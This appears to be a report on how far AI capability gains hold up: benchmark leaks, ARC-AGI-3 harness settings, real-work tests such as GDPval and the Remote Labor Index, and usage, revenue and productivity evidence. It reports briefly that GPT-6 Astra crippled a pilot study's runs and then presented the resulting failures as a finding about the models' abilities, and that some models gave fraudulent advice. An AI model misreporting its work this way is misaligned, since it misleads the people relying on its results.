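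The last row shows how removing a contaminated test can mislead. Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their comparisons for all models. On this calculation, removing it puts Soofi S ahead of Qwen3.5, because GPQA was one of Qwen3.5's strongest results. Removing a contaminated test also discards valid evidence about the other models. Replacing GPQA with a score on new science questions would be better.

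The original report also included a group of "held-out" benchmarks, on which Soofi S beat Nemotron by 6.7 points in English. The developers withdrew the group because it contained GPQA. Readers of the original version might have counted the high GPQA score, the high index and the strong held-out result as three separate pieces of evidence, even though one leak had contributed to all of them.

The reported performance level did not hold up in this case, and neither did the developers' explanation that the gain came mainly from their choice of reasoning material. They now check every training file against an approved list, which should prevent the same mistake. They also scan the final training data for passages that overlap with test questions, though such a scan can miss rephrased questions like these.

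### ARC-AGI-3 and a failure that lasted six months

The ARC-AGI puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it. To reduce the risk of contamination, the foundation takes its leading scores only from puzzles it keeps off the internet.

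ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The foundation compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that takes many actions to win scores lower than one that wins quickly.

Paul cites scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 as an example of collapse, though the two figures may not come from the same model. The contrast supports Paul's broader argument that a test needs only consistent results to rank models, but its results must also carry over to other kinds of question to support a claim about capability. Paul therefore predicts that rewording a test will leave the ranking intact, while changing its structure will make scores collapse. There is strong evidence for the prediction about rewording. Across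 264,761 reworded questions, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, stayed above 0.9, which means more than 95% of model pairs kept their order.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. These are the scores that OpenAI listed for three models on the two tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% |
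| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |

The models score within five points of one another on ARC-AGI-2 and 92 points apart on the newer test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also swap places, so ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to both the scores and the ranking on the newer test.

Part of the difference comes from the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* pointed out that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. A model might work out that one key rotates a piece, press it, and have to work it out again. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long session into a summary, GPT-5.6's score tripled.

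The ARC Prize foundation tested Astra in two setups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% score came from a run with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The software developer Simon Willison reports that the run with the adapter was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

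OpenAI's footnote about the harness applies only to Astra, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% may well come from the standard harness. If so, the fair comparison in that harness is 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra. In the other harness, tripling Sol's score gives a rough estimate of 23%, compared with 99.9% for Astra. The improvement from Sol to Astra is therefore very large in either harness, and larger than the effect of the harness on either model.

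Neither of Astra's scores is definitive. The standard harness is the same for all developers, so it suits comparisons between companies. The adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model, and OpenAI says that its changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the foundation will publish both results side by side from now on. The article's title overstates the harness's role, since the score of 62.7% without the adapter is still far above any score from the spring.

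OpenAI's statement about the harness does not settle what Astra practised during training. Between March and September, developers could have trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and a model trained this way may be less able to learn other unfamiliar things than its score suggests. Some evidence points to a broader gain, including the improvement since Astra on Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers test. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that several reports pointed to a genuine advance, and called its robustness the key open question.

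Other teams have made progress with different methods. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Competitors build their systems for these particular puzzles, so the scores provide little evidence about general ability, but the ARC-AGI-3 result does show that a system can do well on that test without OpenAI's adapter.

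The 0.37% score in March is weak evidence that the 84.6% was an artifact. The foundation looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so the first scores on a new ARC test will be low almost by design, even if the earlier progress on grid puzzles was genuine. The low score is much better evidence against the larger claim that models scoring 84.6% could learn any new task that people find easy. If that claim had been true, the foundation would have struggled to find tasks that people can do and the models can't.

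The low score was also a poor basis for a forecast. Some of the failure came from a harness that discarded the models' reasoning, which developers could fix within weeks, and much of the rest disappeared with the next generation of models. In March, it was right to conclude that the models of the day could not learn an unfamiliar game efficiently in the official harness, but a forecast that language models would be unable to do so for years was wrong by September. Before treating a failure as lasting, a forecaster should check whether it persists when the model can keep its notes and use its normal tools, and whether successive models are improving.

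## Checking scores against real work

New puzzles can show whether a model has learned more than how to solve the old ones, but not whether it would be useful at work. To find that out, some researchers give models jobs that people do for pay and have human judges decide whether the results are good enough to use. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes several such jobs, including preparing a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment company and turning photographs of a pair of earbuds into a 3D model and five animations.

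### What real work adds, and what it shares with benchmarks

A real-work test is still a benchmark, but many of its errors have different causes from those of an exam. Its tasks come from jobs, and the model usually has to hand in a file, such as a spreadsheet or a video, so memorizing a letter or a number won't help. A human judge can notice faults that no automatic checker looks for. Because the standard is paid work, the score also has a practical meaning that an exam score lacks. If a model matches a freelancer on half of a set of projects, it could have saved somebody money on those projects.

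Real jobs also come with missing context. A new employee may have to find out which of five spreadsheets is up to date and what the client really wants. Most real-work tests reproduce little of this. Brand and Burnham note that two of the best known, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, give the model all the necessary information at the start and no feedback. Another test, APEX-Agents, adds duplicate and irrelevant files, but a language model grades the work.

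Tests based on real work also share some weaknesses with ordinary benchmarks. The original work may be on the internet, the harness affects the score, and testers choose tasks whose results they can judge in a reasonable time. Some tasks also get easier over time. About 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed, including one that requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened, so its score could rise without any capability gain.

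### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other people in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which, and typically spend more than an hour on each comparison. The model passes if they rate its work as good as the professional's or better.

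Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch, passing 47.6% of the time on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Ties count as passes, so two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that.

That result covers only clearly specified tasks that a person can do alone at a computer. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, specialized company software or conversations with colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues also cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing some of the context, such as where to find particular data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, largely because it struggled to work out what was missing.

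The pass rate also counts all failures equally. When experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic cases, about 3%, were errors as serious as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A firm could tolerate many slightly dull reports, but perhaps not a single error that serious.

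### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer and more varied work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare the model's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. To pass, it must be at least as good as the freelancer's.

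Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Sehwag, one of the index's creators, says a model might instead produce a beautiful window design that nobody will pay for because the dimensions are wrong.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. HCAMag reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led in mid-2026 with 4.17%, or about ten. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, which would be about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's table. Opus 4.6 already held the top score in February, so the rise from 4% to 41% took about nine months.

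Luck can't explain a rise of that size. With 240 projects, the margin of error puts the first result between about 1% and 5% and the latest between 35% and 48%. A better harness might explain part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first tests had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 still passed only 4% of the projects after the testers allowed far more time and installed more programs.

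### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early version, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye write in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the agents failed all of them.

The larger Epoch Automation Reports followed in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and study design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. These conditions are closer to an ordinary office job than GDPval's are, because the model has to find much of what it needs.

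The judges used a rubric of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee's work. Only a score of 100% would justify handing the task over to a model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

A model can satisfy most of a rubric and still get the most important part wrong. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra limited the output length of the models under test so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

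In November, Hong tested six models, including the two ECI leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's work. None met the employee standard, so even a record ECI score doesn't mean a model can take over this kind of job. This pass/fail result is much weaker evidence about whether the newer models had improved, because a model that satisfies 65% of a rubric and one that satisfies 95% both fail.

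The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once models can do it, models will always seem unable to do the work, because only the tasks they fail remain. A measure of progress should therefore also count the removed tasks.

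### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified can be used to measure directly the gap between passing a test and producing usable code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before. They decided whether they would accept each repair without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

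The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different code or didn't fix the bug.

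OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark mostly found tests that were too strict, whereas these results suggest the tests are too lax. The findings are compatible because OpenAI examined problems that a model kept failing, while METR mainly examined repairs that had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work.

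Maintainers accepted more repairs from newer models, so at least part of the benchmark improvement was real. Acceptance may have risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR regards this as weak evidence. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the score.

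The two measures also improved at different times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, more repairs passed the tests but acceptance hardly changed, because many of the extra passes were poor code. The next Claude model in the sample, Sonnet 4.5, passed only a few more tests but wrote better code. An analyst who compared only two neighbouring models could conclude that the benchmark gain reflected no real improvement, or miss an improvement that barely showed in the benchmark.

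The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt and a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. None of the five models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be much smaller for current models.

### How a low score can rise quickly

A score on the Remote Labor Index can stay near zero while models improve a great deal, and then climb within months, because a client needs the whole project to be right. Suppose a project has 20 parts, and the client rejects it if any part is below standard. If the model has the same independent chance of success on each part, the results are:

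| Success on each part | Projects accepted |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Improving from 80% to 85% on the parts adds only three points to the acceptance rate, but improving from 90% to 95% adds 24. On these assumptions, the acceptance rate rises from 4% to 41% when performance on the parts improves from 85% to just under 96%. Real projects vary and their parts aren't independent, but the pattern fits Sehwag's description of mid-2026 models, which could complete parts of a project but seldom the whole project reliably.

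Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents with one another, to detect progress that the pass rate would miss. On the resulting scale, the freelancers' work scored 1,000 and the agents scored between 411 and 509. The best agent would therefore beat the worst in about 64% of comparisons, though their pass rates were only 2.5% and 0.8%. Newer models generally scored higher.

The rise to 41% is strong evidence that the models of late 2026 are more capable than their predecessors, even though they still fail most of the projects. If leaked answers or a lenient automatic grader had produced the recent benchmark gains, human judges would have had little reason to start accepting many more of the models' animations and floor plans. Most of the projects are also private, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training.

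The level determines what anyone can do with the gain. A client who gave Fable 5.2 a hundred such projects could expect about 41 acceptable results, but would have to check all hundred to find them. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much this checking costs on GDPval, where the average public task takes a professional 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. Suppose the professional lets a model try first, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

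M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the professional needs alone, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but with w at 39% the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, at 12.5%, it was slower than working alone.

By this formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 saves no time until about 28% of its results are good enough. A model could improve from 5% to 25%, a large capability gain, and still not be worth using in this way. At 74%, the process would be about 1.8 times as fast. The formula leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, and the chance that a professional can repair a flawed draft instead of starting again.

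### Samples, judges and training targets

Eleven tasks are too few to measure a low success rate. A model that could do a fifth of Epoch AI's work to the required standard would fail all 11 about 9% of the time. GDPval's public set is larger but has only five tasks per occupation, too few to support claims about any one occupation. The Remote Labor Index can easily distinguish 4% from 41%, but Manus's lead over its nearest rivals in 2025, 2.5% to 2.1%, amounted to a single project.

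Judges' tastes can also affect scores. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. Taste may have influenced the ranking at launch, since Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because experts could sometimes guess from a text's style which company's model had written it.

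Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was much higher, at 94.4%, but two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. If they each accepted 41% at random, they would agree only about half the time, so high agreement on the recent results would be much stronger evidence of reliable judging than it was in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex. Their evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each pass-or-fail decision, so they may have missed faults that a client would find later.

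Developers with an interest in the outcome produced some of the most striking numbers. OpenAI created GDPval and runs the official evaluations, and Anthropic published the 41.3%. OpenAI's first results ranked a competitor's model highest, which is evidence against crude favouritism, but a developer can still choose which results to publish. Outside testing can bring other problems. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, and according to Brand and Burnham, it uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare the models' answers with one another. This removes OpenAI's influence over the results, but also the human judges and the comparison with professionals, and any bias in Gemini's comparisons could affect every score.

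Real-work tests can become training targets too. A developer can study GDPval's public tasks and hire professionals to write thousands of similar ones. Even if the model gets better at that work, the improvement is then weaker evidence of a gain in other fields. The training might also teach habits that suit only the test, such as guessing what a client wants instead of asking. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, which makes memorization harder but doesn't prevent developers from training on similar freelance work.

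### Which work to sample

A new test gives developers less time to prepare, but its makers still have to decide which kinds of work to include. On 1 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners, covering 11 fields that include chip design, law, biology and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting work by its share of the economy, as GDPval did, was a mistake. The best models are expensive and many tasks don't justify the cost, so they think a test of those models should concentrate on the fields where the models will matter most. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate.

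*JobBench* rejects GDPval's selection rule for a different reason, objecting to a purely economic framing of AI at work. It instead uses tasks that workers say they want to hand over to AI.

The mix of tasks in a test can change the apparent rate of progress as well as the level. Suppose a new model improves by 12 points at chip design and 2 points at office writing. A test with 5% chip design and 95% office writing would show a gain of 2.5 points, while one with 80% chip design and 20% office writing would show a gain of 10. Both results would be correct, but the first is a better guide to what most office workers will notice, and the second to what the most advanced models can newly do.

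Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on GDPx at launch, with 12%. Before the end of the month, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%. These two models also led the ECI, so the index and GDPx, which uses newly written professional tasks, had the same top two. Their order is less certain because they are only about six tasks apart on GDPx.

Both models have safety filters that block some requests in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment research, and Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three fields. They consider either ranking defensible, because a blocked model is less useful to a customer but may still be able to do the work. The second ranking is better for judging a capability gain, because a change in safety policy could change the main score even if the model's abilities stayed the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's filters are weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, although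 the model itself now refuses some of the tasks that the older filters blocked.

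## Usage, revenue and productivity data

If a new model can do more paid work than the old one, people should eventually use it more, spend more on it and get more done. Data on usage, revenue and productivity share few errors with benchmarks because they don't depend on test questions that could leak. But many things besides the model affect these figures, and most of the figures change slowly. They can therefore confirm a capability gain, though usually late, and they rarely refute one soon after a model's release.

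### From a better model to an economic figure

A better model has to pass through several steps before it shows up in economic data. The lags below are rough.

| Step | What people measure | What else moves it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Accounts, apps that offer the model | Free offers, bundling, company bans | Days |
| Adoption | Users, tokens | Price, advertising, employers' policies | Weeks to months |
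| Tasks handed over | Share of a task that AI does | Design of the product, trust, legal liability | Months |
| Output | Code written, contracts processed | Targets, splitting of work, time for checking | Months |
| Sales | Revenue of firms that use AI | Demand, competitors, prices | A year or more |
| Measured productivity | Output per hour | The business cycle, other investment, accounting rules | Years |

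The lags depend heavily on the buyer. A company that rents models through an online marketplace can switch by changing one line of code. But IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, expects to need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system. AI companies get paid when customers adopt their models, so their revenue changes well before their customers' sales do.

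A new model's effect is also smaller on national productivity than on individual tasks. Suppose people use AI for tasks that would otherwise fill 10% of a country's working hours. The old model cuts the time for those tasks by 40%, and the new one cuts it by 50%, which frees another 1% of all working hours. If workers turn 40% of the freed time into extra output, national output per hour rises by 0.4%. That would be a very large gain from one release, but productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

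### What usage figures record

The most common measure of usage is a count of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through one connection. The count covers the customer's text, the model's answer and any hidden reasoning. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, never saw the text itself. Their information about what people used the models for comes only from software that classified about 0.25% of the requests, using the first 1,000 characters of each.

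Token usage can grow without any more work getting done. If a new model uses 10,000 tokens to reach the same answer an old model gave in 1,000, usage rises tenfold. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, but its customers surely did not get 14,000 times as much done.

AI companies can learn more than a marketplace can because they have access to users' conversations. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used software to sort conversations with Claude by purpose and by what they produced. Conversations about better-paid work tended to use more tokens. For instance, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The relationship is loose, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical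 assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Usage can rise without any improvement in the model, and the same report contains evidence of two other causes, the product people use and the time of year. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, took a single instruction. People also left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code when the same model served both products. A company that moves its users from chat to a tool like this will see them hand over more work, even if the model stays the same. Time of year also affects usage. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

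Surveys reach people whom the usage logs miss, but their results depend on what they ask. Two US surveys from February 2026 produced three different figures for AI use at work. Gallup found that 50% of employees used AI in their job at some point in the year and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. An analyst who compared Gallup's 28% with Pew's 38% could mistake the difference between the surveys for rapid growth in AI use.

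Epoch AI's polls with the research firm Ipsos give more detail about the use of AI at work. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that in March 2026, half of US adults had used an AI service in the past week. In Epoch AI's results, about half of the employed users used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers a July survey of 1,106 workers about ten common tasks. For 20% of them, AI had taken over at least one task from a colleague or contractor, but it seldom did most of a task. Even in software design, where 57% of those who do such work used AI, only 10% had it do all or nearly all of the work.

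These polls can't yet show a trend. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the October poll changed several questions, including the one on how many days a week people use AI, and these changes may affect the answers. The October poll is the first of a monthly series with fixed core questions, so later polls should be easier to compare.

How many users stay with a model may be a better sign of its capability than how many it has. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's customers by the month they first used a model and counted how many were still using it later. About 40% of the customers who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. The researchers think such lasting groups form when a model solves a problem that earlier ones could not. Llama 4 Maverick, whose Chatbot Arena rank had come from an unreleased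 version, never had such a group, and customers from every starting month left at similarly high rates.

In that case, the customers' behaviour matched the later, lower ranking. But retention is an imperfect guide to capability, because people stay with a model that suits their needs and budget, which may not be the most capable one. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, had one of the most loyal groups of early customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no loyal group but was still among the most heavily used models on the platform.

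### What buyers choose, and at what price

Benchmark scores do predict what paying customers choose, at least in some fields. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, combined weekly OpenRouter data with a capability scale built from Artificial Analysis's benchmark results. Their main estimate, which also allows for speed, brand and other features, amounts to

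share ∝ e^(2.74k) × p^(−0.69)

where k is the model's capability in standard deviations and p is its price per token. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". At equal prices, a model one standard deviation more capable than another should have about 15 times its share of usage. Using the ECI to measure capability gave a similar result.

The link between a model's capability and its share varies in strength by field. In programming, an increase of one standard deviation in capability multiplied a model's share by about 21. For trivia questions the figure was 1.7, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. A programmer finds out quickly whether the code runs, but someone who asks an easy question may not notice which model answered it. Usage is therefore much better evidence for a gain in coding than for a gain in general knowledge.

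Usage and revenue may agree with benchmark scores partly because buyers read leaderboards. An inflated score could attract customers for a few weeks before they find that the model is worse than they expected. Customers' behavior after trying the model is therefore more independent of the score than their behavior at launch.

Price also affects usage. By the formula, a model that costs a tenth as much as an equally capable rival should have 10^0.69, or about five times, the rival's share. An extra 0.58 standard deviations of capability would have the same effect. An analyst who sees only that one model has five times the usage of another can't tell whether price or capability explains the difference.

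A simple plot of price against usage understates how much demand responds to price, because expensive models are usually also better and the two effects partly cancel. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and concluded that demand responds little to price. After adjusting for capability, Zhang and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with a share about 7.5% higher. This estimate comes mostly from comparing different models rather than from changes in a single model's price, and it may be too low if expensive models have advantages that no benchmark measures.

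Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published an investigation by their Republican chairmen into why American firms adopt these models. It gives three reasons: the models are inexpensive, customers can adapt them, and they compete with leading American systems. The first two could increase usage even if the models had not caught up with the best American ones. The chairmen want to limit the use of Chinese models, so they have no obvious motive to praise them, though calling them competitive does support the case that they are a threat.

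So the rise in usage is good evidence that these models are capable enough for the work at their price. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists that work as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. None of it requires the best model, so the firms' choices provide little evidence about whether the Chinese models can do the hardest tasks.

Some of this use doesn't appear in sales figures or marketplace token counts. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and IANS reports that one of them summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the models' developers, and both run the models themselves rather than through a marketplace.

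### Why repeat spending is harder to fake

Developers can tune a model for a one-time test much more easily than they can fool a customer who uses it every day and pays for it every month. A law firm that buys an AI service in January because of an impressive demonstration will probably cancel by summer if the drafts turn out to be useless. Renewals and growing bills are therefore more informative than first purchases, and a year of them from customers who could easily leave is strong evidence that a model does something useful.

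Customers on OpenRouter can and do switch models quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the platform's paid revenue in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although its price and abilities had not changed. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version typically loses half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rival companies.

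This decline is not evidence that the original gain was false. A model released last year gives the same answers today as it did then, but customers now have better options. Revenue can also fall much less than share. Among leading versions still on sale after a year, the median share had dropped by more than 90%, but the platform had grown so much that the median version's revenue was only about 8% lower. Someone checking whether a gain lasted should therefore ask whether customers still pay for that kind of work, from any model, rather than whether they still use the version that first did it.

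Epoch AI hopes that a point on its capability index might one day correspond to a given amount of revenue. Companies' pricing decisions make this difficult. Some companies sell below cost. According to the House investigation, leading Chinese developers do this with support from state funds and subsidized computing. Companies can also launch a model at a low price and raise it later, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Data from the months after such an increase are more informative than data from the months before it, because the remaining customers have shown that they will pay the higher price.

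Distribution can also raise usage and revenue without any gain in capability. When xAI gave its model away through some consumer apps in late 2025, its traffic on OpenRouter abruptly shifted from programming towards more general use. A software company might add an AI assistant to its office programs, raise the subscription price by 10% and report the increase as AI revenue, even if hardly anyone uses the assistant.

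Revenue can also reflect investors' enthusiasm. A start-up might raise $20 million, spend $5 million a year on an AI model and earn $1 million from its own customers. The AI company records $5 million in sales, of which at least $4 million comes from the start-up's investors. If they stop funding the start-up, the AI company will lose that revenue even if its model hasn't changed. Revenue from firms that profit from using AI is better evidence of capability, but AI companies don't usually report it separately.

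Falling prices can keep revenue flat even when the amount of useful work done with AI increases greatly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year, mainly because new models offer more for the money. At that rate, customers would have to buy about 3.4 times as much of it each year to keep their spending constant.

### Trials with programmers

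Usage and revenue show that people value a model. To find out whether it makes them more productive, researchers have to compare the work people do with and without it, and users' own impressions are a poor substitute.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, as Willison reports in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

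The result shows that AI models with high benchmark scores had not made these programmers faster on code they knew well. Many people went further and read it as proof that coding benchmarks were misleading. But the study compared early-2025 AI with no AI, rather than one model with its predecessor, so it could not show whether models were improving. The 19% slowdown might have been 40% with an earlier model.

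METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning group and 4% for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero (38% less time to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more). METR considers even these figures unreliable because many programmers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

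For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 9 hours and four take 4 hours, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the programmer keeps the last four out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. People will hold back more tasks as AI gets better, so a trial of this kind may miss the improvement it was meant to detect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

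One solution is to give everybody AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, and it tests whether the newer model is more useful than the older one. However, the pilot covered only one task, and its result could be measured with a clock. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks with easily measured results.

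Surveys of productivity gains from AI disagree on the direction of change. In METR (2026)'s survey of technical workers, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of programmers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Coding models are unlikely to have got worse over that year. Programmers may have become more realistic, or may now spend the saved time correcting what AI produces.

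The Economic Index has the same weakness. Of the roughly 9,700 people in its linked survey, 86% said Claude made them faster. But Anthropic surveyed only its own users and left out those who rarely used Claude, so the survey mostly missed people who had tried it and found it useless. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. In Epoch AI's more representative July poll, workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

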